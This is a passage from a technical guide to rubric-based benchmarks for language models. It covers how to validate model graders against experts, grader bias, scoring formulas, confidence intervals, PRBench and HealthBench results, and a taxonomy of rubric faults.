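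| Grader | Biology answers, single call | Biology answers, separate calls | DNA orders, single call | DNA orders, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On the DNA orders, a single call worked better for every model, perhaps because the steps of an order are easier to judge together. Dev and colleagues recommend the single call as the default. But most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and all five models are old by late 2026.

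If a grader wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another of equal weight, the total score is still correct. But a benchmark that reports which criteria a response met would contain two errors.

In the same report, GPT-4.1 graded all 48 biology answers in single calls, taking 16 seconds and costing about $0.16. Each human non-expert took four hours and cost $240, and their average error was 18.7%. After the researchers accounted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's accuracy advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

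For a benchmark, judging each criterion in a separate call is probably still better, mainly because rubrics change. If someone repairs or deletes a faulty criterion, the verdicts on the others stay the same. With a single call, deleting one criterion could flip the verdict on another, and nobody would know whether the response or the list caused the change. A single call is fine for a quick look during development, especially with a strong model.

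### Measuring agreement with experts

The simplest measure of a grader is how often its verdicts match an expert's. This measure is misleading when most verdicts are the same. If responses meet 80% of criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as met without reading the responses is right 80% of the time.

Researchers usually report two other measures. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much two graders agree beyond what they would reach by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. **Macro F1** measures how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria separately, then averages the two results so that the rarer verdict counts equally.

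In symbols, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each of the two F1 scores is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For "met", $P$ is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct, and $R$ is the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met. The grader that marks every criterion as met has a kappa of 0 and a macro F1 of 0.44.

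Here is an invented test of a more useful grader on 200 verdicts.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: met** | 126 | 14 |
| **Experts: not met** | 24 | 36 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 162 verdicts, or 81%. It marks 75% of criteria "met" and the experts mark 70%, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$. Kappa is therefore $(0.81 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.53. The F1 scores are 0.87 for "met" and 0.65 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.76. The most useful result is in the bottom row of the table, where the grader passes 24 of the 60 criteria that the experts marked "not met".

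Akyürek and colleagues ran a test like this to choose PRBench's grader. For 101 tasks, two experts and three models graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, criterion by criterion. Each model's figures are its average agreement with the two experts, and the last row shows the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
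| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The models' agreement was slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, but both differences were too small to mean much. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

HealthBench comes with a much larger set of human labels, which other researchers have reused to check their own graders. It contains 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, each with labels from two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to train open medical models, tested Gemma-4-31B on the full set. The model's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against each other. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1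 on 3,000 physician-graded examples and found a macro F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

These labels cover only the consensus criteria, which made up 15% of the criteria in the study of AI Overviews. A good result on HealthBench's labels is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of most verdicts behind a HealthBench score.

### Why matching the experts isn't enough

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when the experts disagree with each other. If two experts give opposite verdicts on the same criterion, either at least one of them is wrong or the criterion is too vague to have a right answer. A grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other is therefore not necessarily as good as an expert.

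Suppose two experts are each right about 85% of criteria and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other 74.5% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 85% of the time. A grader that copied the first expert would agree with her 100% of the time and with the second expert 74.5% of the time, an average of about 87%. The copy therefore scores higher on average agreement than the perfect grader, even though it is wrong about 15% of the criteria.

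The experts and the model can also share a mistake, such as the belief that a spoken loan agreement is never binding. Collecting more verdicts won't reveal the mistake, but someone who checks the law will find it.

A grader can also match human agreement and still be unreliable, because humans sometimes agree very little with each other. The MeditronFO team had a model grader compare pairs of answers to medical cases that clinicians had already compared. On the question of which answer was safer, the grader's kappa with the clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306. Both values are too low to justify relying on the grader or the clinicians for a judgement about safety.

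A grader's measured agreement also depends on which cases are used. Over all 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed, the grader's kappa for which answer was better overall was 0.361. On the 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous, it was 0.595. Testing a grader on cases with a clear answer is reasonable, but in a benchmark it will also have to grade unclear ones. For the lending conversation, these would include most questions of tone.

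### What changes when the grader changes

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also compared their grader's scores with published ones. OpenAI had reported HealthBench scores for its open model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The MeditronFO team reran the model at the same low reasoning effort and graded its answers with Gemma-4-31B and then with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Grader | Full set | Hard set | Consensus criteria |
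|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published scores) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma's scores are 6.9 points above the published scores on the full set and 11.6 points above on the hard set, but 6.4 points below on the consensus criteria. OpenAI and the MeditronFO team generated the answers separately, which could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Gemma's scores on the full and hard sets are higher than even those OpenAI published for the model at its highest reasoning effort.

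The lower two rows don't have this problem because both graders judged the same answers. Switching the grader from Gemma to Qwen raised the score by 9.4 points on the full set and 15.8 on the hard set, which would be a substantial improvement if it came from a better model.

Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the shared ones, so no single correction would make their scores comparable. Yet both graders had passed the test against HealthBench's physicians with nearly identical results. Similar performance on labelled data therefore doesn't guarantee that two graders' scores can be compared.

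Changing the grader shifts some models' scores more than others, which makes the choice of grader more important. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models use 931 criteria to grade the same reports by three AI research agents.

| Research agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Gemini 3 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

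Both graders rank the agents in the same order, but the gaps between the agents' scores are very different. OpenAI's agent leads Grok's by 4 points in the first column and by 15 in the second. The lead of Gemini's agent over OpenAI's is statistically significant only when Claude is the grader. The two graders gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, roughly twice the rate for criteria that asked for lists or detail.

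The choice of judge can also change which model ranks higher. In the MeditronFO pairwise comparisons, one small medical model won 34% of the time against the base model it was trained from when Qwen3.8-27B was the judge, 51% with Gemma-4-31B and 71% with Muse-Glimmer-30B.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from 2026, agreed with the clinicians' unanimous choices on 65.5% of pairs, while the much smaller Gemma-4-31B agreed on 76.6%. These choices were overall preferences, not verdicts on single criteria, but the results are a good reason to test a grader rather than rely on its reputation.

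### Graders that favour their own family

A model grader may give higher scores to its own responses or those of related models, which researchers call self-enhancement bias or self-preference. One explanation is that a model rates its own writing style as clear and convincing. Narrow criteria should reduce this bias compared with an overall rating, because style has little to do with whether a response mentions the savings. A vague criterion such as "is supportive" still leaves a lot of room for it.

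For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting judged over 7,000 response-criterion pairs. The researchers used these judgements to measure self-enhancement bias and build graders with less of it. They also cut the cost of evaluation by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Labels like these are necessary because leniency alone isn't favouritism. Suppose a grader passes its own family's responses on 70% of criteria and other models' responses on 60%. Its family may simply have written better responses. If experts also found rates of 70% and 60%, there is no sign of bias. If they found 62% and 58%, the grader was too generous by 8 points to its own family and by 2 points to the rest, so it favoured its family by 6 points. In symbols, the bias is

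$$(g_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{own}}) - (g_{\text{other}} - e_{\text{other}})$$

where $g$ is the grader's pass rate and $e$ is the experts' pass rate on the same criteria.

PRBench could have reported this figure but didn't. Its grader, o4-mini, is made by OpenAI, as are GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which took the top places on its hard tasks. The validation test used responses by GPT-5 and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts on both, so the result doesn't show whether o4-mini graded GPT-5's responses more leniently.

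Graders don't always visibly favor systems from their own model family. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched graders from Claude to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Google's research agent gained 12 points, but OpenAI's gained 15. Without expert labels, this shows only how the two graders differ.

A common precaution is to use graders from several model families. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took the majority vote of three models for their pairwise comparisons and also reported each model's results separately. The separate results are more valuable, because a majority vote can hide that a conclusion depends on one grader.

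### How to validate a grader on a labelled sample

A team can test its own grader in a week or two with a few hundred expert verdicts. The procedure below combines the precautions above, and its numbers are suggestions.

1. Collect responses to about 30 conversations from at least three models, including a weak one and one from the grader's own family. Choose about 300 pairs of a response and a criterion. Include plenty of negative and required criteria, and plenty that responses are likely to fail.

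2. Have two experts label every pair separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote the response. Let them answer "cannot tell".

3. Have the experts discuss each disagreement and check any disputed facts. If they still can't agree, the criterion is probably at fault, so reword it or remove it. Keep the original labels, because they show how well the experts agreed before the discussion.

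4. Set aside half of the conversations, with all their labels, for the final test. Use the other half to improve the instructions.

5. Run the grader exactly as the benchmark will run it, with the same model version, the same instructions and the same number of criteria per call. Run it twice to see how often it contradicts itself, but don't mistake consistency for accuracy.

6. Count wrongful passes and wrongful failures separately, then calculate kappa and macro F1. Repeat the count for negative criteria, for required criteria, for each category and for each model family.

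7. Calculate every response's rubric score from the experts' labels and again from the grader's verdicts. If the two sets of scores put the models in a different order, the grader isn't ready, however good its kappa is.

8. Read all the errors in the first half and look for a common cause, such as reversed verdicts on negative criteria. Fix it, then run the final test once on the half that you set aside.

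When the grader does badly, adding a few labelled examples to its instructions may help. Rao and Callison-Burch found that five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on students' answers to chemistry exam questions from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail is riskier. When Dev and colleagues tried it, GPT-4.1's error barely changed on student essays but rose from 9.8% to 43.6% on a test of harmful responses.

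A sample this small gives only rough estimates. If a grader agrees with the experts on 81% of 200 verdicts, the true figure could easily be 5 points higher or lower. The margin is wider for the rate of wrongful passes, because that rate is calculated only from the criteria that responses failed. Verdicts on the same response also tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 verdicts on 30 responses give a less precise estimate than 300 verdicts on 300 responses.

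The test applies only to the setup the team tested. A new model version, a reworded instruction or a switch from separate calls to a single call can change the verdicts, so the team should keep the labelled sample and repeat the test on it after each change. If the grader itself changes, the team should also regrade the old responses before comparing them with new ones.

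## Turning verdicts into scores and pass rates

A benchmark has to turn thousands of met and not-met verdicts into one figure for each model. The same verdicts can produce quite different figures, because benchmarks differ in how they treat penalties and what they count.

### From one response to a whole benchmark

The score for one response is still the points earned divided by the positive points available, and a model's overall score is the average of these scores over all the prompts:

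$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ji}\, z_{ji}}{\sum_{i:\,w_{ji}>0} w_{ji}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight of criterion $i$ in the rubric for prompt $j$, $z_{ji}$ is the verdict on that criterion (1 or 0), and $n$ is the number of prompts.

Suppose a new reply to the lending question, response Z, meets all five positive criteria but also states as fact that the brother will never repay. It earns 30 points, loses 8 for N1 and scores $(30-8)/30 = 0.73$. Response X scored lower, at 0.67, because it took account of the savings and supplied a short message but did nothing else. A penalty only subtracts points, so a thorough response can still score well after a serious error. An author who thinks that any response that meets N1 should fail needs to set a bar for passing rather than increase the penalty.

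Averaging by prompt gives every prompt the same influence, however long its rubric is. The alternative is to divide the total points earned across all prompts by the total points available. A rubric with 120 positive points would then count four times as much as the lending rubric, mostly because its author wrote more criteria. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), which tests ways of combining several models' answers, weights every task equally so that longer rubrics don't count more. Its rubrics range from 16 to 77 criteria.

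### Scores below zero

A lending reply that shows only the two flaws scores -0.40. Raising a negative score to zero is called clipping, and the result depends on when a benchmark does it.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on one prompt and -0.4 on another. The average is 0.10, and clipping it changes nothing. Clipping each score before averaging turns -0.4 into 0, and the average becomes 0.30. Clipping first can never give a lower result, because it only raises negative scores to 0.

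Akyürek and colleagues average the scores for PRBench, then clip the result. They say they follow HealthBench, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, describe HealthBench's official method the same way. But Ravichandran and colleagues give a short program for scoring HealthBench that clips each response's score before averaging.

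The difference could matter when researchers compare their own results with published ones. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for their clinical assistant on HealthBench's hard subset, next to a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they clipped each response's score at zero and OpenAI didn't, the comparison favours their assistant. The advantage is probably small, since a system that averages 0.68 can't have many responses scoring far below zero.

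It would be larger for weak models. Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that scored 15% to 21% on HealthBench. A substantial share of these models' responses scored zero or less.

Some benchmarks keep negative scores instead of clipping them to zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests knowledge of Saudi dialect and culture, does this on the grounds that a wrong answer with fabrications added is misleading, not merely unhelpful. For some qualities, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives no points for an omission and deducts half a criterion's points for an error, but it limits each response's score on each quality to between 0 and 100, so an answer full of errors can score the same as an empty one.

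Averaging first seems better, because harmful advice should count as worse than no advice. The drawback is that one very bad response can cancel out several good ones. On a rubric with 10 positive points and 30 penalty points, a response that earns no positive points and incurs every penalty scores -3, which cancels out three perfect responses. A team that averages first should check how many responses scored below zero, and whether a few of them account for most of the drop in the average.

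### Measuring from the worst possible response

PRBench has a second formula, the min-normalised score, which avoids negative numbers altogether. It measures how far a response has risen from the worst possible total:

$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ji}\, z_{ji} + N_j}{P_j + N_j}$$

$P_j$ is the sum of the positive points for prompt $j$, and $N_j$ is the sum of the possible penalties, written as a positive number. For the lending rubric, $P_j$ is 30 and $N_j$ is 12. The worst possible response now scores 0 and the best possible response scores 1.

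One argument for this score is that the ordinary one depends on whether a criterion is worded positively or negatively. A rubric author could replace N1 with a positive criterion, "avoids stating as certain that the brother will not repay", worth 8 points, and the rubric would still reward and punish the same behaviour. The table shows the effect on four responses.

| Response | Ordinary score | Ordinary score, N1 rewritten | Min-normalised score, either wording |
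|---|---|---|---|
| Z: everything, plus N1 | 22/30 = 0.73 | 30/38 = 0.79 | 34/42 = 0.81 |
| X: A1, A2 and A5 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 28/38 = 0.74 | 32/42 = 0.76 |
| Blank | 0/30 = 0 | 8/38 = 0.21 | 12/42 = 0.29 |
| N1 and N2 only | -12/30 = -0.40 | -4/38 = -0.11 | 0/42 = 0 |

X gains 7 points out of 100 from a change of phrasing, while its min-normalised score stays the same. Akyürek and colleagues also note that adding negative criteria automatically lowers the ordinary average. The third row shows the drawback of the min-normalised score, where a blank response gets 29% for avoiding mistakes it had no chance to make.

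Min-normalising can't change the order of responses to the same prompt. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\tilde{s}_j = 1 - \frac{P_j}{P_j + N_j}\,(1 - s_j)$$

Within a prompt, every response's distance from a perfect score shrinks by the same factor, which is $30/42$ for the lending rubric. The factor differs between prompts, so the order of two models' average scores can change. In this invented example, the first prompt has no negative criteria and the second has as many penalty points as positive ones.

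| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| Model K, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| Model J, min-normalised | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| Model K, min-normalised | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |

Model K wins on ordinary scores because it did much better on the second prompt. Min-normalising halves the gap on that prompt but doesn't change the gap on the first, so Model J wins. Min-normalising reduces the influence of prompts with heavy penalties, which is hard to justify if the penalties are there because bad answers to those prompts are dangerous.

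PRBench uses the ordinary score for its main results and the min-normalised score to compare categories, which is sensible because some categories contain only penalties. When N1 is the only criterion in a category, the min-normalised score is 1 if the response avoids the flaw and 0 if it shows it. Because the min-normalised score is never lower than the ordinary one, a report that shows both should warn readers that they aren't directly comparable.

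### Three averages that can disagree

The average rubric score, the unweighted criterion pass rate and the response pass rate are all percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose two models answer the same ten prompts. Each rubric has two required criteria worth 8 points each and eight others worth 3 each, for a total of 40.

- On every prompt, Model P meets one required criterion and five of the others.
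- On five prompts, Model Q meets both required criteria and six of the others. On the remaining five, it meets one required criterion and two of the others.

| | Model P | Model Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion pass rate | 60% | 55% | P |
| Average rubric score | 57.5% | 60% | Q |
| Responses that meet both required criteria | 0% | 50% | Q |

Model P meets 60% of the criteria, but none of its responses are acceptable. Model Q has an average score of 60%, and half its responses pass. These averages don't show how likely a user is to get an excellent, useless or middling response to a single question.

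The response pass rate is closest to what most people mean by a pass rate, but it depends heavily on what a response must do to pass. The median legal rubric in PRBench has 17 criteria. If a model met each one 90% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all 17 on only 17% of prompts ($0.9^{17} = 0.17$). Real failures tend to cluster in the same responses, so the true share would be higher, but still far below 90%.

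Strict pass requirements are nevertheless common in tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a testing company's account of its methods, lists a set of 100 questions about long PDF documents that the company grades "all-pass", and a programming test in which failing any blocking check scores zero. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests legal work with files, the best model at the end of October 2026 passed 27.08% of the tasks. That pass rate isn't comparable with a rubric score of 27%, which would mean much worse work.

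Criterion pass rates can also be calculated in two ways, by pooling all the criteria or by averaging the pass rates for each question. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI research products on 104 questions about finance. Its final rubrics have between 6 and 47 criteria, so pooling gives some questions nearly eight times the influence of others. The paper therefore reports both rates. For the leading product, Kimi, the pooled rate was 58.58% and the average was 59.48%. Reporting both rates also lets readers see that the ranking hardly changed.

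### Why 60% has no fixed meaning

A percentage also depends on which criteria the authors kept. Luan and colleagues began with 14,450 candidate criteria written by language models, and kept the 3,687 on which three model graders agreed for every report. They then removed 1,087 that didn't separate the products, all but 31 of which every product met. This lowered Kimi's pass rate from 69.95% to 58.58%, although its reports and the verdicts on them hadn't changed. The order of the ten products stayed the same.

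Both figures are correct. The lower one is more useful for telling products apart, because the gap between best and worst widened from 26 points to 36. But neither shows that Kimi's reports are 59% or 70% as good as they should be. Adding easy criteria to a benchmark can raise every score, and removing them can lower every score, even if nobody intends it.

Scoring a few responses of known quality makes a percentage easier to interpret. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, graded expert solutions to other cases as if they answered the question. These well-written but irrelevant solutions scored 0.0, as did answers that only repeated the facts of the case. *GPBam* acknowledges that this is an easy test for the grader, because it can see the correct solution. A team could learn more from the top of the scale by having an expert answer 20 of the prompts without seeing the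 rubrics. A model's 60% looks respectable if the expert averages 70%, but not if the expert averages 95%.

### How uncertain a score is

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of the questions that people might ask, and a different sample would give a different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true average in about 95 of 100 such samples:

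$$S \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prompt scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin is $1.96 \times 0.25/\sqrt{300} = 0.028$, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

The prompt is the right unit for calculating the margin of error, because verdicts on the same response tend to be correlated. A reply that misunderstands the lending question, for example, will miss the savings, the smaller loan and the repayment terms because of a single mistake. With 17 criteria per prompt, 300 prompts give 5,100 verdicts. Treating these as independent at a pass rate of 60% gives a margin of only 0.013, which is too small.

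Response pass rates are less precise than average scores because each response counts as either 0 or 1, which spreads the results more widely. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error on 300 prompts is 5.7 points.

*GPBam* calculates its uncertainty from its 81 cases in this way. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.42, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.10 and the next model 43.77. According to the paper, the data separate the first model, the second model and the other thirty as a group, but the scores within that group are too close together to rank.

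**Comparing two models.** When two models answer the same prompts, it is better to subtract one score from the other on each prompt and calculate the interval for the differences. Prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6, the margin on the difference is 0.025, compared with 0.040 if the two sets are treated as unrelated.

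Akyürek and colleagues ran five models on PRBench's hard tasks, once with web search and once without, and concluded that search helped o3 and Grok 4 Fast but hurt the other three. This looks right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose finance score dropped from 0.266 to 0.207, but not for GPT-5. GPT-5's finance score fell from 0.394 to 0.382 while its legal score rose from 0.377 to 0.383, and both changes are well within the margin of error for a sample of this size.

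**Repeated runs.** A model can give a different response each time it sees a prompt, so researchers often run the whole benchmark several times. The best way to use the extra runs is to average each prompt's scores first, then calculate the interval from those averages. The margin becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2/r}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between prompts, $\sigma_r$ is the spread between runs on the same prompt and $r$ is the number of runs. Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 0.22 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.12, which together give the 0.25 used above. Running 300 prompts three times instead of once reduces the margin from 0.028 to 0.026. Running 900 different prompts once reduces it to 0.016, for the same number of responses. New prompts are worth much more than new runs, although they cost far more expert time.

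Luan and colleagues ran the same grading call three times on a sample of reports, and 9% of the verdicts changed at least once. If these changes are independent and a rubric has 17 equal criteria, they add only about half a point to the margin of error over 300 prompts, and the observed spread of the scores already includes this. Luan and colleagues also dropped each of their three graders in turn, and the ranking of the products stayed almost the same.

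A consistently generous grader is a bigger problem, because adding more prompts doesn't average out its bias. The 9-point rise in HealthBench scores from changing the grader, described in the previous section, is three times the 3-point margin. A confidence interval calculated from one grader's verdicts doesn't include this kind of error, so a report should give a second grader's scores separately.

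### Hard subsets

Benchmarks often include a harder subset so that scores have room to rise. PRBench averaged all tested models' scores on each prompt and took the lowest-scoring half of the prompts, which gave 300 finance tasks and 250 legal ones. HealthBench's hard subset has 1,000 of its 5,000 conversations, chosen because leading models did badly on them.

Choosing prompts this way necessarily lowers the scores. According to Scale AI, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.51 on all the finance tasks and 0.50 on all the legal ones in November 2025, but 0.39 and 0.37 on the hard halves, so it scored about 0.63 on the easier half in both fields. The best model's score of 0.37 on legal questions therefore depends as much on how the questions were selected as on the model.

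Some of the drop can also come from luck. Suppose all the prompts were equally hard, and their average scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lower half would still average 0.04 less than the full set, and that gap would vanish in a new run. PRBench averaged over 20 models, so chance variation in single responses mostly cancels out, and most of its drop probably reflects real difficulty. But the difficulty may come from the rubric. If a rubric requires something odd, every model will fail it, and the prompt will end up in the hard subset. Anyone who builds a hard subset should review its rubrics again.

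Selecting hard prompts by the original models' low scores also slightly favours newer models. Some of those low scores may be due to bad luck, which makes the original models look worse on the selected prompts but doesn't affect models that weren't used in the selection.

### PRBench's results, then and now

When PRBench appeared in November 2025, the best scores on its hard tasks were 0.39 for finance and 0.37 for law. Akyürek and colleagues repeated these scores in the July 2026 conference version, so they are easy to mistake for current results.

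Legal scores have risen since then. In early December 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard had these models at the top, with GPT-5 Pro and three newer models for comparison.

| Model | Legal score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.23 ± 0.47 |
| Muse Spark Open | 59.76 ± 0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.81 ± 0.34 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 58.57 ± 0.41 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.89 ± 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.97 ± 0.03 |
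| GPT-6 Astra | 48.32 ± 0.78 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.08 ± 0.96 |

These figures almost certainly cover all 500 legal tasks rather than just the hard half, because GPT-5 Pro's score of 49.89 matches its 0.50 on the full set. The best legal score has therefore risen from 50% to 61% in about a year. Comparing the new 61% with the old 37% from the hard half would make the gain look more than twice as large. The text above the leaderboard still describes the November 2025 results on the hard half, where no model reached 0.40.

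The margins in the table are too narrow to be confidence intervals of the kind calculated above. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin would be about 2.2 points. Claude Fable 5.2's margin of 0.03 points could reflect variation between prompts only if its scores on 500 very different legal questions were almost identical. So the margins must show how much the average moved when Scale AI repeated the test. They indicate fairly well whether rerunning the same questions would give the same order, but not whether new legal questions would. Judged by the 2.2-point margin, Muse Spark 1.3's lead of 1.5 points over Muse Spark Open is too small to show which is better, but its lead of 11 points over GPT-5 Pro is large enough.

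The lower half of the table is more surprising. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available in late 2026, yet it scored almost 7 points below GPT-5 Pro, which is more than a year older. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost 10 points below its predecessor, though Scale AI ran it at a lower effort setting. These gaps are too large to be noise. They could reflect worse legal advice or shorter answers that cover fewer of the listed points. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

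## Finding faults in a rubric

When a strong model scores badly, the cause may be its answers or the rubric. A rubric is **reliable** if different graders reach the same verdicts with it, and if one grader reaches the same verdicts again when repeating the work. It is **valid** if its criteria test what makes a response good. The tests of model graders described earlier mostly measure reliability, so a rubric can easily pass them while testing the wrong things.

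### Reliable but not valid

Here is an invented rubric of this kind for the lending conversation.

| Criterion: the response... | Points |
|---|---|
| uses the word "savings" | +9 |
| contains a message addressed to the brother | +8 |
| lists at least three options | +5 |
| has headings | +5 |
| is under 600 words | +3 |

Two graders would agree on almost every verdict. But a response could say "You have savings, so lend him the money", list three ways to send it, add headings and a one-line message, and score 100%. A careful reply that warned about losing "your emergency cushion" would lose 9 points for using a different word. Kappa and macro F1 would not reveal the problem, because the experts and the grader would be answering the same poor questions correctly.

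### The nine faults

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, from the data company Snorkel AI, sorts rubric faults into nine types. The researchers collected 255 expert annotations on 85 existing rubrics, some written by people and some by models. GPT-5.2 proposed ways to group the first comments, and the experts revised the groups over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new types.

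The examples below are invented. They assume that the user has also mentioned saving $250 a month.

| Fault | Faulty: the response... | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | gives sensible advice about the loan | offers an alternative to lending the full $5,000 |
| Ungrounded verification | correctly works out how long it would take to replace the money | states that replacing $5,000 would take 20 months |
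| Non-atomic | explains the risk to the savings and to the relationship | write one criterion for each risk |
| Missing criteria | *(nothing tests the message the user asked for)* | add "supplies a message to the brother" |
| Misaligned | recommends an investment for the savings | delete it, because the user didn't ask for one |
| Rigid | advises lending exactly $1,000 | accept any alternative to the full sum |
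| Redundant | warns that the brother may not repay; *separately,* says the user could lose the money | keep one of them |
| Hackable | lists at least ten risks | explains a risk using a fact the user supplied |
| Miscalibrated weighting | keeps the message short (+9); *separately,* states the effect on the savings (+2) | swap the weights |

Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria make verdicts less reliable. The other six faults make the rubric less valid.

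**Ungrounded verification** is the easiest fault to miss, because the criterion can be clearly worded. If a task asks for the totals of 30 invoices and the criterion is "totals are correct", the grader knows what to check but has no correct totals to compare the answers with. HealthBench's shared criterion forbidding factual errors has the same fault.

A **rigid** criterion has the right aim but accepts only one way of achieving it, while a **misaligned** one has the wrong aim. The paper's example of misalignment is a rubric that demands five academic citations in a haiku about winter.

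Related criteria aren't always redundant. For example, "The reply contains a message" and "The message is short" test different things, although a reply with no message can't do well on either. The paper suggests imagining the rubric without one of the criteria. If the rubric would still test the same things, that criterion is redundant.

To find a **hackable** rubric, the author can ask whether a poor response could easily earn full marks. The fault often comes from counting things, such as tips or citations, without checking whether they are relevant.

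The paper goes too far when it suggests that its nine types cover everything without overlapping. Its labelling instructions still mention "self-contradictory" and "low signal" rubrics, which are real problems but aren't among the nine. A rubric contradicts itself if it rewards a response for recommending a loan and also for recommending a refusal, and a criterion that every response meets doesn't help distinguish between responses.

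### Asking a panel what is essential

The content validity ratio, used in the section on weights to compare criteria, can also identify criteria that don't belong. It ranges from -1, when nobody on the panel calls a criterion essential, to 1, when everyone does.

Suppose the panel for the lending rubric consists of a financial planner, a debt adviser, a family therapist, a mediator and someone who has lent money to a relative.

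| Criterion | Essential votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Takes account of the savings | 5 of 5 | (5 - 2.5)/2.5 = 1 |
| Supplies a message | 4 of 5 | (4 - 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6 |
| Offers an alternative | 3 of 5 | (3 - 2.5)/2.5 = 0.2 |
| Advises written terms | 2 of 5 | (2 - 2.5)/2.5 = -0.2 |
| Keeps the message under 150 words | 0 of 5 | (0 - 2.5)/2.5 = -1 |

The average is 0.12. If someone rewrites the savings criterion so that a response only has to use the word "savings" twice, probably no one on the panel will vote for it. Its ratio would then drop from 1 to -1, and the average to -0.28.

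The average is a poor overall mark for a rubric, though. Deleting the word limit would raise it from 0.12 to 0.40, even though a rubric can reasonably include optional criteria. The panel's votes, like PRBench's agree-or-disagree votes, can't be used to identify a missing criterion. Five votes are also very few. If all five members voted at random, there would be a 19% chance that at least four called a given criterion essential.

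### Damaging good rubrics on purpose

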